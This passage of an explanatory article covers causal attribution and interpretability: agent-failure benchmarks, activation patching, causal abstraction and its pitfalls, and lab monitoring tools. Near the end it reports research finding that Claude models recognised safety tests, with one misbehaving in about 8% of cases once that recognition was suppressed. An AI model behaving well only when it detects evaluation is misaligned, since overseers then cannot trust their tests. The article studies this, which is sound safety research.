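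A certificate covers only the behaviour tested, and another agent might use a tool that depends on something the saved state leaves out. In these tests, the script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so the final result never differed, and checking it alone would have missed the problem. Nobody has yet measured whether such a problem changes what a real agent does.

Exact matches may be impossible with hosted models. When the researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of four answers matched. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 answers.

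### How accurate transcript readers are

Looking for the faulty step by reading a transcript takes much less compute than hundreds of reruns, and researchers usually score this approach by its agreement with human labels. The standard benchmark is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods with six models. The best combination of method and model identified the labelled step in 53% of the shorter runs, which average about 9 steps, and 24% of the longer ones, which average about 52. Their method uses hypothetical corrections without executing them, and it requires the task's correct answer.

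Simpler methods do worse. In *ReCast* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash read transcripts step by step and found the labelled step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22% to 27% for the same approach on Who&When, but about 60% if an answer within three steps of the labelled one counts as correct. Naming the responsible agent is also easier than naming the step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that the older GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the longer runs and the right step in 7%.

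Stronger models still disagree about the exact step. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, read 20 failed runs. Any two agreed on the decisive event in only 9 to 12 of the 20.

Labels are also an imperfect standard. Shen and colleagues compared the measured chances of success with the steps that four OpenAI models marked. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, though the measurements often can't identify that step exactly either. It is more telling that the success rate did not fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps they tested. They used as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, so they could have missed small drops, but large ones were clearly rare.

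High agreement with labels can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time in their data. The same rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. Replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while it could still have reached the goal, so no action had made success impossible, and the label marked where the agent stopped.

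## Intervening inside a network whose structure is unknown

Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its calculations, can change the network's internal values, called activations, while it computes an answer. The computation is then a fully specified structural causal model, because every activation has a known equation and the input determines all of them. One can test whether an activation was needed for an answer by changing it and running the rest of the network.

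But a large network computes millions of activations, and a list of the ones that mattered would explain very little. The structure that is still unknown is a smaller causal model with variables a reader can understand, such as "these two symbols match".

### Copying a value from one run into another

Activation patching means running a network on two inputs and copying one or more activations from one run into the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two pairs of symbols and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If each input is 0 or 1, the first layer computes

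h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

Let a = h1 + h2 and b = h3 + h4, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one. The remaining layers compute

output = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99 × (a + b))

and the answer is "alike" if the output is 0. (The paper prints 0.99 without the minus sign, which would give wrong answers.)

| | Inputs | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Output | Answer |
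|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 0, 1 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | not alike |
| Run B | 1 0, 0 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | not alike |
| Run A with h1 and h2 from run B | 0 0, 1 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | alike |

The patched run returns "alike", although neither original run did. That is the correct answer for the first pair of run B and the second pair of run A, since neither pair matches. So h1 and h2 together seem to record whether the first pair matches, and in run A that match was necessary for the answer "not alike".

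### When a small model is a faithful summary

The patch supports a simple algorithm: check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the results. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, introduced a way to test such claims about neural networks. An alignment gives each variable of the small model its own group of activations and a rule for translating their values. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention on these groups,

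translation of (the network's run after the intervention) = the small model's run after (the translated intervention)

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches made in both the network and the algorithm. They copy h1 and h2 between runs of the network on two inputs, copy the value of "the first pair matches" between runs of the algorithm on the same two inputs, and compare the final answers. The score is the share of input pairs for which the answers agree.

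The small network has 16 possible inputs, which makes 256 ordered pairs of inputs. With h1 and h2 assigned to the first check, the answers agree for all 256 pairs. With only h1 assigned to it, they agree for 176, or 69%. This second alignment misses every difference that appears in h2, although its agreement rate might pass for partial success.

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore searches for a rotation of the activations that puts each variable on its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues report that no group of neurons in a network trained on this same task matched the algorithm, but that they found the algorithm after rotating the activations.

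### Backup components

Suppose a language model completes "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana" whenever a certain score is positive. A main component adds 3 to the score and the rest of the network subtracts 1, for a total of 2. A backup component adds 2.5 only when the main one is inactive. Removing the main component therefore lowers the score only to 1.5, so the model still answers "Juana".

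The main component's probability of necessity (PN) is correctly 0, because the model would have given the same answer without it. The component still affected the actual run. If the investigator holds the backup at 0, its value in that run, removing the main component lowers the score to −1 and changes the answer. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause allows the investigator to hold the backup fixed in this way. An investigator who doesn't know where the backup is can hold all later components at their recorded values, but this also blocks any real influence that passes through them.

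Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes two findings of this kind in real models. In the name task, when researchers removed the primary attention heads (components that move information between words), backup heads took over. Other researchers found that later layers compensate for removed layers, which they called the Hydra effect.

Removing a component can also exaggerate its importance. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero, an arbitrary value, reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because these values hardly vary between questions. The model depends on this near-constant signal, but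 Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about any particular capital.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons in today's models are understandable. In one of his demonstrations, according to Yavuz, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers does not.

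Yavuz tested how many neurons such a change requires in three smaller models. He used questions that take two steps to answer, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question covering only the first step ("Who is the main character?"). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and replacing the activations of random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

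In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. But it makes sense, because the neurons' effects roughly add up and many different combinations can overcome a small lead.

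The neurons' meaning is also less clear than the change from "Scar" to "Simba" suggests. Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the correct answer's lead. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting "Scar" rather than from inserting "Simba".

The algorithm a network implements can be ambiguous too. XOR, for example, can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. When they started instead with two candidate algorithms, both passed the interchange tests perfectly,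 in a total of 159 different placements.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced this number but did not make the explanation unique. These are toy networks, and real models may be less ambiguous. However, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

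Méloux and colleagues take seriously the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is enough for questions about inputs, since every correct account of the XOR network gives the same output for the same A and B. But the PN of an internal step depends on which account is used, because "A or B" is a step in only one of the two algorithms.

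### Mappings that fit almost anything

A good match between a network and an algorithm is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom in translating activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, most importantly that every input produces a different pattern of activations. The mapping can then work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the pattern and assigning the values the algorithm would compute.

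They tested this on the name task with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched even untrained models, which cannot do the task, with up to 100% accuracy. When they limited the mapping to rotations, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only after training.

The theorem proves only that a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But the untrained models achieved their scores on held-out examples, so testing on more inputs of the same kind is not enough. A better check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

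Geiger and colleagues accept that any claim about a network's algorithm depends on which class of mappings is permitted, and argue that the class should be chosen for how well it helps to predict and generalise. Many researchers permit only linear mappings. This prevents the lookup-table problem, but would miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, as some small networks do.

Linear mappings can also mislead. Suppose one neuron's activation is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and no later part of the network reads it. Another activation makes the next verb plural if it is above zero, and is −0.2 in both sentences. A rotation can combine the two into one coordinate, their sum divided by √2. Copying this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's raises both activations by 1. The second goes from −0.2 to 0.8, so the verb becomes plural, as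 if the network used gender to choose the verb's number.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such combinations parasite features and found one in a plausible explanation of how a language model does arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and may do so by storing whether to carry a one. Using a slightly extended rotation, the researchers found two dimensions through which they could add or remove the carry. But deleting both dimensions only lowered accuracy to 98.8%, about as much as deleting random dimensions did. The two dimensions were sufficient to control the answer but apparently not necessary for the addition, though the researchers acknowledge that backup components could also explain the small drop.

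The other evidence is geometric. For the carry, the direction that separates the inputs is at right angles to the direction that changes the output, whereas the two can line up for a genuine feature, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

Researchers still disagree about when such a match is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that an intervention is misleading if it relies on directions that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such directions, and that the method still predicts and controls behaviour. *Parasite Features* avoids part of this dispute by objecting to the link between two unrelated directions, whether or not the network ignores one.

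### Partial tools in use

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how these produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

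The urgency is partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tests of the written steps less informative. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for putting a language model's activations into words. One language model turns an activation into a description, another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training does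 not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A description can help researchers choose which internal state to change, but they have to intervene on that state to find out whether it affected the answer.

### What the weights add to PN and PS

When the cause is in the prompt, access to the weights adds little, because running the model on the changed prompt is enough. The weights provide exact token probabilities instead of estimates from repeated runs, but the analyst must still choose a coupling between the original and changed runs.

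The main gain is being able to treat internal states as causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, partly because it often recognised them as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when researchers subtracted the internal direction associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Since it had behaved well every time before the change, Tian and Pearl's bounds meet at a single value, which gives the direction's normal strength a PN of about 0.08 for good behaviour. This value is not the PN of the recognition itself, because the subtraction removed the recognition only partly and may have changed other things too.

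Internal access can also distinguish mechanisms that produce identical outputs. For instance, someone who could read the program of the bank that rejects all women could see whether it checks gender or credit first. In a neural network, answering the same question requires an alignment between activations and concepts like "credit", and the answer is only as reliable as that alignment.

The weights don't determine what should count as the absence of an internal cause. Yavuz's 12 neurons seemed to matter with only one of two replacements, zero or a value from another question. The weights also don't describe the world outside the model, such as how a raise would change an applicant's savings.
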